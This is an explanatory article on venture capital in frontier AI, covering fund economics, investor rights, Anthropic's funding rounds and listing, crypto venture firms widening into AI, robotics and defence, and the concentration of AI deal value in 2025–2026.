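# Venture capital in frontier AI: where the money moves, what it signals and who gains influence

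## How venture funds work and how an investor can influence a company

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies return little or nothing, so the investors depend on the few that grow very large. The industry took shape in the United States after the Second World War and has financed semiconductor makers, biotechnology companies and many of today's big internet businesses. According to the US National Venture Capital Association's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), AI companies received 65% of the money in US venture deals in 2025. Some of the largest sums went to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Whether that money gives anyone influence over the labs depends first on whose money it is and on the terms of the investment.

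### From limited partner to start-up

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund, which is a limited partnership with a fixed life, and acts as the fund's general partner (GP). The GP picks the companies, negotiates the deals and decides when to sell. The limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families, supply the cash and have no part in day-to-day decisions. A teachers' pension fund can therefore own part of an AI company through a venture fund without having any say in what the company or the fund does.

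LPs do get a mandate, which sets out the fields and stages in which the GP has told them it will invest. Some mandates are wide. The crypto investor Framework Ventures raised $400 million for its fourth fund in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that its founders would not name their LPs but described them as funds of funds (which invest in other funds), an Ivy League endowment, sovereign wealth funds and nonprofits. The founders plan to invest in "frontier technology", meaning crypto, AI, robotics and energy. LPs who accept a mandate that wide have little reason to complain if the firm shifts from one of those fields to another.

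An LP that commits $10 million pays in instalments, typically over three to five years, as the GP finds companies to back. If it misses a payment, it can forfeit its interest in the fund. Committed money that the GP has not yet invested is called dry powder. A fund is supposed to wind up after about ten years, with an extension of a year or two if necessary, but many now run far longer. Adam Grosher of the J. Paul Getty Trust, an LP, spoke in November 2025 of holding funds that were 15, 18 and even 20 years old. Funds run long partly because companies take years to list. According to the NVCA, the median venture-backed company that listed on a stock exchange in 2025 had taken its first venture money 7.85 years earlier, so a fund that made such an investment in its third year could be nearly eleven years old when the company listed.

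GPs earn money in two ways. The first is a management fee, usually 2% of committed capital a year, or $20 million a year on a $1 billion fund, regardless of how the investments perform. The second is carried interest, or carry, usually 20% of the profits, which the GP collects only after the LPs have received their capital back and a preferred return of about 8% a year. In the NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million, and the GP takes about $40 million and the LPs about $260 million. The GP's share is a fifth of the entire $200 million profit, so the example treats the 8% as a threshold after which the GP shares in all the profit. Because the fee depends on the fund's size, it can be a large part of the GP's income. Over ten years at the full rate, a $1 billion fund pays $200 million in fees, as much as the GP would earn in carry on a $1 billion profit.

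However, a rising valuation does not give LPs the cash they want. They track distributions to paid-in capital (DPI), the cash a fund has returned divided by the cash they put in. A fund whose holdings have tripled on paper has a DPI of zero if it has sold none of them. The NVCA puts recent distributions over twelve months at 12% of the value of funds' holdings, below the long-run average of 17.8%. LPs who are waiting for money from old funds commit less to new ones, so a GP who hopes to raise another fund has a stake in when a company sells itself or goes public. The company's managers may prefer a different timetable.

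### Why funds chase a few possible giants

Venture returns follow a power law, meaning a few investments produce most of a fund's gains. PitchBook analyst Kyle Stanford (2025) reports in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* that around 80% of venture investments return no more than the original stake, while fewer than 5% return at least twenty times the stake.

Suppose, ignoring fees, that a $100 million fund makes 20 investments of $5 million each. Sixteen return half their cost on average, for a total of $40 million, and three return three times their cost, for a total of $45 million. These nineteen investments return $85 million, so without the last one the fund would lose money. If the last company returns twenty times its cost, the total rises to $185 million and the fund makes a decent profit. To triple the fund, that company would have to return 43 times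 its cost.

If the fund were ten times larger and followed the same pattern, the winner would have to pay out $1 billion instead of $100 million. If the fund still owned 10% of the company at the end, the company would have to be worth $10 billion instead of $1 billion, and far fewer companies ever reach that value. A big fund can make many sensible investments in middling businesses without any of them mattering to its result, so its partners look in the same places as everyone else for the few companies that could become enormous.

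A curve fitted to venture returns also shows how much they depend on extreme outcomes. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) draws on several data sets, including two from the investor Correlation Ventures that cover more than 21,000 and more than 27,000 investments. It proposes a power law with exponent 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35 times cost. If 2.05 is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual, the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is (0.35/x)^1.05. On that reading, about a third of investments make a profit, and about 1.4% return more than twenty times their cost.

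The average is harder to estimate because it depends on where the curve stops. The paper calls unlimited returns unrealistic and puts the industry's best results over two decades at 50 to 1,000 times the stake. The average investment returns about 1.6 times its cost if the curve stops at 50, and about 2.4 times if it stops at 1,000. The whole difference comes from returns above 50 times the stake, which roughly one investment in 180 reaches. Both averages are probably too high, since most failures return nothing and the curve gives each of them at least 0.35 times its cost.

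### What a funding round gives an investor

A start-up raises money in rounds, and each round sets a price for its shares. If investors and founders agree that a company is worth $40 million before a round, and the investors put in $10 million, the post-money valuation is $50 million and the investors own 20%. The post-money valuation equals the price per share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares after it. Each later round creates new shares, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. This is called dilution. In the NVCA's example, a founder's stake falls from 100% to 70% after the first round, then to 50%, then to 35%. Investors are diluted too unless they buy more shares, and most venture firms reserve part of each fund to do so.

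Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The main financial right is the liquidation preference. Suppose the company above does poorly and sells for $20 million. A 20% holder of common shares would get at most $4 million, but an investor with a standard preference can take back its full $10 million before common shareholders receive anything. Headline valuations tend to run high because they price every share as if it were the newest preferred one, even though other shares may lack such rights. Gornall and Strebulaev, finance researchers cited by the NVCA, found that post-money valuations overstate fair value by about 50%.

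Preferred shares also tend to give investors board seats and vetoes over new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter. Several firms normally share a round. The lead investor negotiates the terms and takes the board seat, while the others pay the same price per share but have a smaller role. These control rights are set by contract, so a larger investment does not necessarily bring more of them. They mostly allow investors to block decisions. An investor with a veto over acquisitions can stop a merger, but cannot use that veto to make the company release a product or hold one back.

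### Who else finances frontier labs

Venture firms provide only part of a frontier lab's money. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Four investment firms, including the venture firm Sequoia Capital, led the round. The other investors included the sovereign funds GIC, Temasek and MGX, the mutual-fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and three memory-chip makers. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the total.

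A cloud company's incentives differ from a venture fund's. It invests its own money, has no limited partners expecting cash back after ten years, and can earn the money back as revenue when the lab rents its computers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC put the investment in these partnerships at more than $20 billion and noted that all three cloud companies also build AI models, so each competes with the lab it funds and supplies.

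Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth, and the state may care about national industry as well as profit. According to the NVCA, they took part in seven of the ten largest US venture deals of 2025. The same sovereign fund can be both an LP in a venture fund and a direct shareholder in a lab, so its money is easy to misclassify.

Lenders are owed repayment with interest but usually have no share in the company's growth. The categories overlap here too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement in which notes from the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. Public shareholders came last, when Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC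 News, 2026).

### What $1.2 billion buys

Even a large venture fund is small compared with these sums. The crypto investor Paradigm raised $1.2 billion for a fund in July 2026, according to The Block's *Paradigm raises $1.2 billion fourth fund* (2026). If a fund of that size had put all its money into Anthropic's May round, it would have bought about 0.12% of the company (1.2/965).

No sensible GP would put a whole fund into one company, because that would leave its risk unspread, and fees would take part of the money anyway. A more typical investment of 5% of the fund, or $60 million, would have bought about 0.006% of the company. Even together, the round's investors got less than 7% for their $65 billion. A 20% stake, which cost $10 million in the small start-up above, would have cost $193 billion here.

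The imaginary purchase would have gone well so far. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at a value of about $1.75 trillion, which would make the stake worth at most $2.2 billion, and somewhat less after dilution. The fund's DPI on the stake would still be zero until it sold shares and paid its LPs. But the purchase hardly fits the power law, because a twentyfold return from a $965 billion valuation would require Anthropic to reach $19.3 trillion, nearly four times the value of Apple, the most valuable listed company when Anthropic went public. Investors who paid the May price must have expected either a smaller multiple at better odds or a company larger than any that has existed.

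Voting power can differ widely from ownership, so the 0.12% stake is not a measure of influence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports projected stakes for Amazon and Google that are each more than a hundred times as large, but in shares that generally carry no vote. Under Anthropic's listing prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' company gets 50.1% of the general vote through a share with no claim on profits.

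### Five routes to influence

An investor has influence when a company acts differently than it would have without that investor. The formal means of influence are votes, board seats and vetoes. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and an investor with a veto can block decisions that need its consent. If an investor has only one director on the board, that director can read the board's papers and argue, but a majority can outvote them.

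An investor can also influence a company without a vote by attaching conditions to its money. It may split its commitment into tranches, parts that it pays later and often only if the company meets agreed targets. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reports. Even without written conditions, an existing investor has some leverage over a lab that spends more than it earns, because the lab has to raise more money and the investor can decline to provide it. That leverage depends on a shortage of other investors, so it is very small when they are competing for a place in the round.

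Mainly cloud and chip companies can influence a lab by controlling its supplies. A lab cannot train a model without computing power, and moving to another provider takes time and engineering work. The FTC found that cloud companies in the partnerships its staff studied had gained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, along with equity and shares of revenue. A venture firm may offer its companies some cloud credits, but it seldom owns anything that a frontier lab could not buy elsewhere.

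Venture firms claim to offer advice and networks. They help companies recruit senior staff, meet customers and find their next investors. The NVCA cites research by Gorman and Sahlman, who found that lead investors spent about 80 hours a year on site with each company where they held a board seat. Two working weeks from an experienced partner may matter a great deal to a start-up of ten people, but probably matter less to a company worth a trillion dollars. A trusted adviser to a chief executive could still have influence at a company of any size, and that influence would leave little trace in the documents.

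The last route is political activity, which a venture firm can take without owning a share in any frontier lab. Investors lobby, give to campaigns and lend people to governments, and this can change the rules for every lab, including those they never funded. The NVCA wants one federal standard for AI in place of differing state laws, and it counts preserving carried interest's favourable tax treatment among its successes of 2025.

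## What funds announce and file: from crypto into AI, robotics and defence

In 2026, four venture firms known for crypto widened their newest funds to include AI and other technologies. Crypto covers digital tokens such as Bitcoin, the blockchains on which people trade them (shared ledgers that no single company keeps), and the businesses built on those blockchains. Crypto funds often hold tokens as well as shares. Because many tokens trade every day, a fund's value can halve in a few months, but its partners can also sell when prices are good, without waiting for a company to go public.

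Outsiders know these funds mainly through their announcements and their yearly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The announcements are partly advertisements to founders, and the filings include fund sizes but little about strategy. The partnership agreements, which set out the funds' mandates, are private.

### Paradigm's denial and its fourth fund

Matt Huang, a former partner at Sequoia, and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, started Paradigm in 2018. In May 2023, half a year after the exchange FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, a crypto news site noticed that Paradigm had removed every mention of crypto from its home page. Sraders (2023) reported in *A new Paradigm?* that an unnamed LP had heard nothing from Paradigm about the website or any change of focus. The founder of a portfolio company said that Paradigm might no longer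 be "at the top of the list" of investors to recommend to a newcomer.

Paradigm denied that it was leaving crypto. Its chief operating officer, Alana Palmedo, said the new wording stressed the firm's research. Huang wrote that the firm had "never been more dedicated to crypto" and mentioned that some of its researchers had been tinkering with AI.

The LP had reason to be annoyed even if AI was the better investment. An endowment picks a crypto manager to fill one part of its portfolio and probably pays somebody else to invest in AI. If the crypto manager starts investing in AI companies too, the endowment ends up with more AI and less crypto than it chose, and crypto specialists are picking some of its AI companies.

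Paradigm kept investing in crypto and raised another $850 million venture fund in 2024. But in April 2025 it also led a $50 million round for Nous Research, a developer of open AI models, and in July 2026 it closed the $1.2 billion fund. Paradigm's *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* describes a firm that invests "first in crypto, and now across AI, robotics, and other frontiers". Its examples outside crypto are Nous, the drone delivery company Zipline, the manufacturer SendCutSend and True Anomaly, which works on defence in orbit. Its crypto examples include the trading platform Hyperliquid and Tempo, a blockchain that Paradigm started with the payments company Stripe. The denial of 2023 was therefore right about crypto but a poor guide to Paradigm's AI investing, since the firm was leading AI rounds within two years.

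### Andreessen Horowitz drops "crypto"

The general venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a separate crypto arm in 2018. By May 2026 the arm had raised $9.8 billion across five funds. Weiss (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*, asked whether the arm would follow its rivals into AI. A spokesperson replied, "Fund 5 is 100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs."

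On 22 October, less than six months after its May statement, Andreessen Horowitz renamed its crypto arm a16z Frontier and opened the same $2.2 billion fund to AI, robotics and other new technologies. *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops 'crypto' from name of blockchain fund* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports this reversal alongside the May statement. The line between crypto and AI had already blurred in June, when the arm led a $33 million seed round for Ornn, which develops financial products for the market in AI computing power.

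Chris Dixon, who leads the fund and signs his posts "cdixon", explains the change in *a16z Frontier* (cdixon, 2026). He argues that banks and payment companies now use blockchains routinely, so "crypto company" is no longer a useful label. He also presents the change as a return to his earlier investing, since he was backing drones and virtual-reality headsets soon after he joined a16z in 2013. He expects AI to produce new kinds of product, including autonomous machines and networks through which software agents deal with each other.

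Most of this was as true in May as in October. Banks were already using blockchains before the summer, and Dixon's drone investments were a decade old. Something else must have changed, perhaps the supply of good crypto deals or the appeal of the word "crypto" to founders, but we can't tell what from the announcement. Lower crypto prices may have contributed. In May, Weiss put Bitcoin and Ethereum around 40% or more below their 2025 highs.

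The LPs had committed money to a fund its managers called wholly crypto. The arm told some of them about the change before announcing it publicly, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. Whether it also needed their consent depends on the partnership agreement. An LP that dislikes the new scope can hardly stop paying, so in practice it can only stay out of the next fund.

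### Haun, Framework and Dragonfly

Katie Haun, a former federal prosecutor and a16z partner, announced $1 billion in new funds in May 2026. *Announcing Fund II* (Haun, 2026) lists three interests: rebuilding payments and banking, turning assets such as securities and gold into tokens, and the "agentic economy", in which AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf. These agents need a way to make small payments for data or software at any hour, and Haun expects cryptographic tools to be important for this. Much of this would still count as crypto investing, and Haun told Bloomberg, "We're not pivoting to be an AI fund" (Quartz, 2026). Quartz also reports that the firm will divide the money equally between early and later-stage companies and invest it over two to three years.

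Framework Ventures moved further from its origins. It made its name with early investments in decentralised finance (lending and trading run by software on blockchains) and raised $400 million for crypto in 2022. Its new fund is the same size but also covers AI, robotics and energy. Weiss (2026) reports in *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund* that Framework had already invested about half of it when it announced the fund in June. Framework's account is easier to check than most because the firm was describing investments it had made as well as plans. One of those investments was in Mecka AI, a robotics data company whose $60 million round Framework led, according to The Block's *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund* (2026).

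Michael Anderson, a Framework co-founder, said in the same announcement that the firm had always been a "frontier fund" and had started with blockchain only because it was the most contrarian bet available. Dixon tells much the same story about himself. Both may be sincere, but neither firm's earlier fundraising gave LPs much reason to expect robotics investments.

Dragonfly stayed with crypto, closing a $650 million fund in February 2026 while one of its partners, Rob Hadick, was talking of a "mass extinction event" among crypto venture firms. In *Crypto venture firm Dragonfly closes $650 million fourth fund*, Schwartz (2026) attributes the firm's success to financial businesses such as Ethena, which issues a token designed to hold the value of a dollar, and the betting market Polymarket. So Dragonfly also changed direction, but within crypto, moving from plans for a blockchain-based internet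 towards finance.

By July, Dragonfly partner Haseeb Qureshi was calling AI the most important technology of the century but still expected exponential growth in crypto, according to 蕃新聞's *AI熱潮吸金加速OG退場 Dragonfly高層揭加密韌性與增長潛力* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an interview. Qureshi thought the mood in crypto was worse than after FTX's bankruptcy and warned investors not to assume that present conditions would last. Such statements go out of date quickly. In June, Khatri (2026), in *Why crypto VCs are expanding beyond crypto*, listed Dragonfly and a16z crypto as two large firms that were staying with crypto, but only one of them was still doing so four months later.

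| Firm | Fund raised in 2021 or 2022 | Fund raised in 2026 | Scope of the 2026 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Crypto, AI, robotics and other new technology |
| a16z crypto, now a16z Frontier | $4.5 billion | $2.2 billion | Crypto in May, wider from October |
| Haun Ventures | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Crypto, finance and AI agents |
| Framework Ventures | $400 million | $400 million | Crypto, AI, robotics and energy |
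| Dragonfly | At least $500 million | $650 million | Crypto |

The five firms raised $5.45 billion in 2026, over 40% less than in the boom of 2021 and 2022. The two largest raised about half as much as before, with wider mandates. The one firm that kept a pure crypto mandate had no obvious trouble raising money. However, all five managed to raise a fund while others in the industry did not, so they are a poor sample.

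### Selling, widening and choosing other funds

A headline about money moving from crypto into AI can describe a fund that sells its tokens, a crypto fund that may now invest new money outside crypto, or a limited partner that gives its next $10 million to a different manager. Only the second requires a crypto firm to change its plans, and a fund that sells its tokens may put no money into AI.

When a fund sells a token, somebody else buys it, so the sale by itself takes no money out of crypto as a whole. The fund then normally pays the proceeds to its investors. Quartz, citing TechCrunch, reports that Haun Ventures bought distressed crypto assets, sold some of them at peak prices in 2025 and returned the money to its investors. Those investors could put the cash into an AI fund or a new crypto fund, or spend it on something else. Paradigm might be able to reinvest proceeds directly through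 its original 2018 fund, which has no fixed date for winding up and can hold public as well as private investments. But The Block describes it as a fund for crypto companies, and there is no public sign that Paradigm has sold tokens from it to buy AI shares.

A wider mandate affects only money that a fund has not yet invested. Paradigm's new fund equals about a tenth of the nearly $12 billion the firm managed at the end of 2025, and the older holdings stay where they are until somebody sells them. The mandate also allows investment outside crypto without requiring a particular share, so Paradigm's announcement would be accurate whether it put 80% of the fund into crypto or 20%.

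The investors Khatri interviewed gave several reasons why crypto funds are widening their scope. Thomas Klocanas of Strobe Ventures, which is staying with digital assets, said that a firm with a couple of billion dollars could not find enough good crypto deals to invest it all. That explanation fits Paradigm and a16z better than Framework, whose fund is a fifth of that size. Framework's partners say they are following founders they know into robotics and AI. Both explanations could be true, and management fees are another reason. At the usual 2% fee, a $1.2 billion fund earns its managers $24 million a year, and a firm that can no longer fill a fund of that size with crypto has to widen its scope or accept a smaller income.

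LPs' choices are the hardest to see, because most funds do not name their LPs. The managers told Khatri that the push to widen beyond crypto came from them, not their investors. Ray Hindi of L1D, whose firm invests in other funds and so is an LP, was less sure. He said the need to raise capital increasingly shaped mandates, and that rich individuals and family offices liked "hot trends" while pension funds were still willing to commit to crypto-only strategies. He added that he would not invest in a crypto firm competing outside crypto, and that he expected most firms attempting this to fail. Hindi sells crypto expertise to pension funds, so he has an interest in saying this, but he also decides where money goes.

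General venture firms have clearly found it easier to raise money from LPs. The Next Web compared Haun's $1 billion with recent fundraising of $7 billion by Sequoia, $10 billion by Thrive Capital and $15 billion by a16z as a whole. Together, those three firms raised $32 billion, nearly six times what the five crypto investors raised in 2026. These totals don't show whether LPs moved money from crypto funds to the larger firms, because a pension fund that backed Thrive may never have owned any crypto.

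### Why assets under management mislead

Venture firms registered with the SEC report their assets under management (AUM) every year. The figure combines the value of a fund's holdings with money that the fund's investors have promised but not yet paid in. It goes up when prices rise or a firm raises a new fund, and down when prices fall or the firm returns money to investors. A fund worth $1 billion that sells half its holdings at the top of the market and pays out the cash will report the same $500 million as one that lost half its value in a crash.

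The filings for 2025 include both kinds of decline. *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink* (Weiss, 2026) reports that assets under management in a16z's four crypto funds fell almost 40% in a year, to $9.5 billion. That implies a total of around $15.5 billion a year earlier, and a drop of about $6 billion. Weiss's sources said that the crypto arm had begun to return capital from its first three funds, and one said that it had timed the payments to the market's highs in 2025, so the drop alone doesn't show that the arm performed badly.

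Weiss, citing the newsletter Newcomer, reports that the first of those funds has a DPI of 5.4. If LPs paid in the full $350 million, they have received about $1.9 billion in cash. Even if the fund paid all of it out in 2025, which is unlikely, that would account for about a third of the $6 billion. The rest is some mixture of falling prices, payments from the second and third funds, and the managers' own share of profits, which can't be separated using the AUM total. The remaining $9.5 billion was still more than the $7.6 billion the four funds had raised.

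Multicoin Capital's assets under management (AUM) fell by more than half, to nearly $2.7 billion, probably because token prices fell. Multicoin also runs a hedge fund, which makes it very sensitive to those prices. It managed nearly $9 billion in 2021 and lost much of that after FTX failed. Its AUM recovered, then fell again when Bitcoin dropped from October 2025. Pantera Capital's AUM fell too, but Pantera had returned money to investors after five of its portfolio companies went public.

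Haun Ventures was the only leading crypto firm in Weiss's comparison to grow. It grew by more than 30%, or roughly $600 million, to almost $2.5 billion in a year when it was raising a $1 billion fund. If LPs had committed 60% of the new fund by December, those commitments would explain the whole increase, with no gain from older investments.

Haun's older investments had mixed results. It invested in the payments company Bridge at a $100 million valuation, and Stripe later acquired Bridge for $1.1 billion. It also invested in OpenSea, a market for digital collectibles, at a $13.3 billion valuation, which a major investor later marked down to $1.4 billion. A single figure for assets under management (AUM) combines these results with the newly raised money.

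For the same reason, the fall in a16z crypto's AUM is no evidence that a16z moved $6 billion from crypto into AI. The parent's AUM passed $100 billion while the crypto funds shrank, but a16z did not transfer the money between funds. The crypto funds paid money out to their own LPs, and other LPs, or perhaps some of the same ones, made new commitments to the parent's other funds.

### Robots, drones and weapons

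Robotics and defence are easier for a medium-sized fund to enter than frontier AI. PitchBook counted 62 venture deals in defence and security robotics in the last quarter of 2025, worth about $1.7 billion, and 63 in industrial robotics, worth about the same. The average deal in each category was around $27 million. A $1.2 billion fund can lead a round of that size, take a board seat and still have money for dozens more deals.

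Crypto investors have backed robotics companies. YZi Labs, formerly the venture arm of the crypto exchange Binance, led a $52 million round for RoboForce, which makes robots for industrial labour. RoboForce uses data from its robots in the field to train the model that controls the next ones, and its founder, Leo Ma, told YZi Labs that this required patient capital. Framework has invested in Mecka AI, which sells similar data. Rajiv Patel-O'Connor, a partner at Framework, compared the intelligence of today's robots to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write passable paragraphs but do little else. He clearly expects robots to improve as language models did after GPT-2, which makes investing now attractive to a fund.

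Paradigm is one investor among many in its two best-known companies in this area, and both were well established before it announced them. Zipline has flown medical supplies in Rwanda since 2016, and a16z was an early investor. In January 2026 Zipline raised more than $600 million at a valuation of $7.6 billion from investors including Fidelity and Tiger Global. True Anomaly, which builds spacecraft that can approach and inspect other satellites, raised $260 million in April 2025, partly as debt, in a round led by the venture firm Accel.

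Governments are important customers for both companies. The US Space Force gave True Anomaly a $30 million contract in 2024 to demonstrate its spacecraft meeting another company's in orbit. Zipline delivers ordinary goods to American homes, but its African business serves national health systems. In November 2025, the US State Department promised Zipline up to $150 million to expand in Africa as governments there sign contracts for the service.

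Much bigger funds back the largest defence start-ups. Anduril, which makes autonomous aircraft, sensors and the software that connects them, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's firm, led the round and put in $1 billion, nearly as much as Paradigm's entire new fund. Founders Fund had helped create Anduril, and one of its partners, Trae Stephens, is Anduril's chairman. Shield AI, whose software flies military aircraft without a pilot or a satellite signal, raised $240 million in March 2025 at a valuation of $5.3 billion. Investors in that round included a16z and two arms manufacturers, L3Harris of the United States and Hanwha Aerospace of South Korea, both of which can also become Shield AI's customers.

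A defence company's prospects depend on government procurement, unlike an app's. In 2025 Anduril took over a US Army headset programme with a spending ceiling of $22 billion. The Army can spend far less than that, but few other customers could offer a start-up even the possibility of such a sum. This puts the Army in a strong position. It can set specifications and delay or cancel orders, whereas a venture investor with 5% of the shares has little say in those decisions.

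Makers of general-purpose robots depend less on governments and have drawn a more mixed group of investors. Figure, which builds humanoid robots, raised more than $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation in September 2025, in a round led by Parkway Venture Capital, a relatively little-known firm. Physical Intelligence, which develops models that can control many kinds of robot, raised $600 million that November, led by CapitalG, an investment fund of Google's parent, Alphabet. The Japanese group SoftBank led a round of about $1.4 billion for Skild AI, a competitor, in January 2026. None of these lead investors came from crypto. The crypto firms have mostly joined established companies' rounds or led smaller rounds.

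### FTX's stake in Anthropic

The largest known transfer of crypto money to a frontier lab happened before any of these firms changed its mandate. In April 2022 Anthropic, then about a year old, announced a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. About $500 million came from FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, rather than from a venture fund. Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to causes related to the risks of advanced AI, so his motives were probably not only financial.

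The investment made up more than 85% of the round but carried no voting rights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt seven months after the announcement. In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits had helped pay for his companies' investments.

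Anthropic therefore had a large shareholder under the control of a bankruptcy court, with a legal duty to raise cash for creditors. The estate's shares carried no votes. If they had, the sale could have been a serious problem, because the buyers would have gained a say in the company. The estate held 7.84% of Anthropic in early 2024. It sold about two thirds of that stake in March for $884 million and the rest by June for about $450 million. The largest buyer, at $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund.

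Anthropic's founders seem to have had more say over the sale of FTX's stake than FTX ever had over Anthropic. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the founders could object to proposed buyers and that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. FTX, which held almost 8% of the shares but had no vote, therefore could not freely choose the buyer.

The estate received about $1.3 billion, some 2.7 times what FTX had paid. If it had kept the stake and later rounds had diluted it to a quarter of its 2024 size, the stake would have been worth about $34 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026. The estate could not reasonably have waited, because its job was to repay creditors. Crypto firms considering the labs now face a much higher entry price. In Anthropic's May 2026 round, the same $500 million would have bought about 0.05%.

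### How much reaches a frontier lab

"Frontier" has a broader meaning in the name a16z Frontier than in "frontier lab". It covers almost any technology whose market does not exist yet, and a frontier lab is one possible investment among thousands. In his post, Dixon says he expects work on models and infrastructure to continue, but that the technology is already good enough to support a new generation of products, and he wants to fund those rather than the labs.

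The investments that the widened funds have publicised fit this. Ornn deals in the price of computing power, and Erebor, in which Haun has a large stake, is a bank. Framework's new holdings include Mecka AI and the energy network Daylight, while Paradigm's list includes drones, metal parts and spacecraft. Firms choose such examples to attract founders, so their announcements may leave out other investments. Still, it would be odd for a fund trying to establish itself in AI to keep quiet about a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

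Nous Research comes closest, since it does train models. It is best known for its Hermes series, which it began by further training open models released by companies such as Meta. This costs a tiny fraction of building a leading model from scratch. Nous has also worked on training models across computers in many places, using a blockchain to coordinate them, where a crypto investor's knowledge is useful. Paradigm says it backs Nous to keep AI open. If that works, it would affect the frontier labs by giving their customers an alternative, but Paradigm would have no say within the labs.

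Paradigm also has a connection to OpenAI that does not depend on owning shares. The two worked together on EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in the programs that run on blockchains. A lab that wants to measure these abilities has reason to listen to people who know those programs well, so Paradigm's engineers give it modest technical influence.

Hypersphere Ventures, a small crypto investor, was the only firm in Khatri's article to name a holding that includes a frontier lab. It owns shares in SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Hypersphere's founder, Jack Platts, said the firm had paid for access to certain private companies, which suggests that small crypto investors have little part in the negotiations in which a lab sets its terms.

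The funds' rules and sizes make large investments in labs unlikely anyway. Framework's new fund invests between $1 million and $50 million in companies up to their Series A, usually the first large round after the seed money, and every established lab is far past that stage. Even newcomers can be too expensive. Mirendil, an AI research company, raised a $200 million seed round in June 2026, half the size of Framework's fund. The round was co-led by a16z, whose general funds had also backed xAI in 2024, so a16z's crypto arm has little need to compete with its parent for such deals.

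If all four funds that widened beyond crypto had put their combined $4.8 billion into Anthropic's May round, leaving nothing for crypto, they would have supplied only about 7% of the round and bought 0.5% of the company.

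## What deal databases show about the concentration of AI funding

Anthropic's May round made up about 45% of the venture money that US start-ups raised between April and June 2026. Comparisons like this come from deal databases such as PitchBook, CB Insights and Crunchbase. They collect data on funding rounds from press releases, regulatory filings and investors, sort the companies by field and sell access to the results. Their totals for the same quarter can differ by tens of billions of dollars.

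Venture funding can be concentrated in one field, in a few companies within that field, or in a few venture firms that raise most of the money for new funds. All three kinds of concentration were extreme in the first quarter of 2026. AI's share of funding and the largest companies' share then fell, but at very different speeds.

### AI's share of the money

AI companies received 86% of the money invested in US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the venture industry's association. The last row of the table comes from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, by the newsletter writer Dominguez (2026), and all other rows come from *Venture Monitor*.

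| Period | US deal value, AI | US deal value, everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $121 billion | $237 billion | 34% |
| 2023 | $71 billion | $96 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $116 billion | $99 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $209 billion | $110 billion | 65% |
| January to June 2026 | $356 billion | $57 billion | 86% |
| January to September 2026 | $427 billion | $89 billion | 83% |

The share was highest in the first quarter, when PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) put it at 88.8%. Subtracting each cumulative total from the next gives about 82% for the second quarter and 69% for the third, but these estimates are rough because PitchBook revises its figures.

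Worldwide the share is lower, because the companies that raised the most are American. CB Insights (2025) put AI at 51% of global funding in the first nine months of 2025. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a summary of CB Insights data in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts it at 71% for the same months of 2026, or $495.5 billion out of $698.3 billion. In the third quarter alone, the share was 55%.

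AI's share of the number of US deals barely moved, from 43.3% in 2025 to 43.2% in the first half of 2026, so the whole jump in its share of the money came from larger rounds. The five largest deals of the first quarter, all for companies that PitchBook classes as AI, totaled $195.6 billion. Without them, AI's share of the money would have been about 58%. The "86% to AI" figure mostly reflects how much OpenAI and Anthropic raised, and doesn't mean that nobody funds anything else.

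### How few companies

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of all US deal value. Concentration had already been rising. Stanford found that the ten largest deals accounted for 38.9% of the money in the first nine months of 2025, up from 18.8% in 2015.

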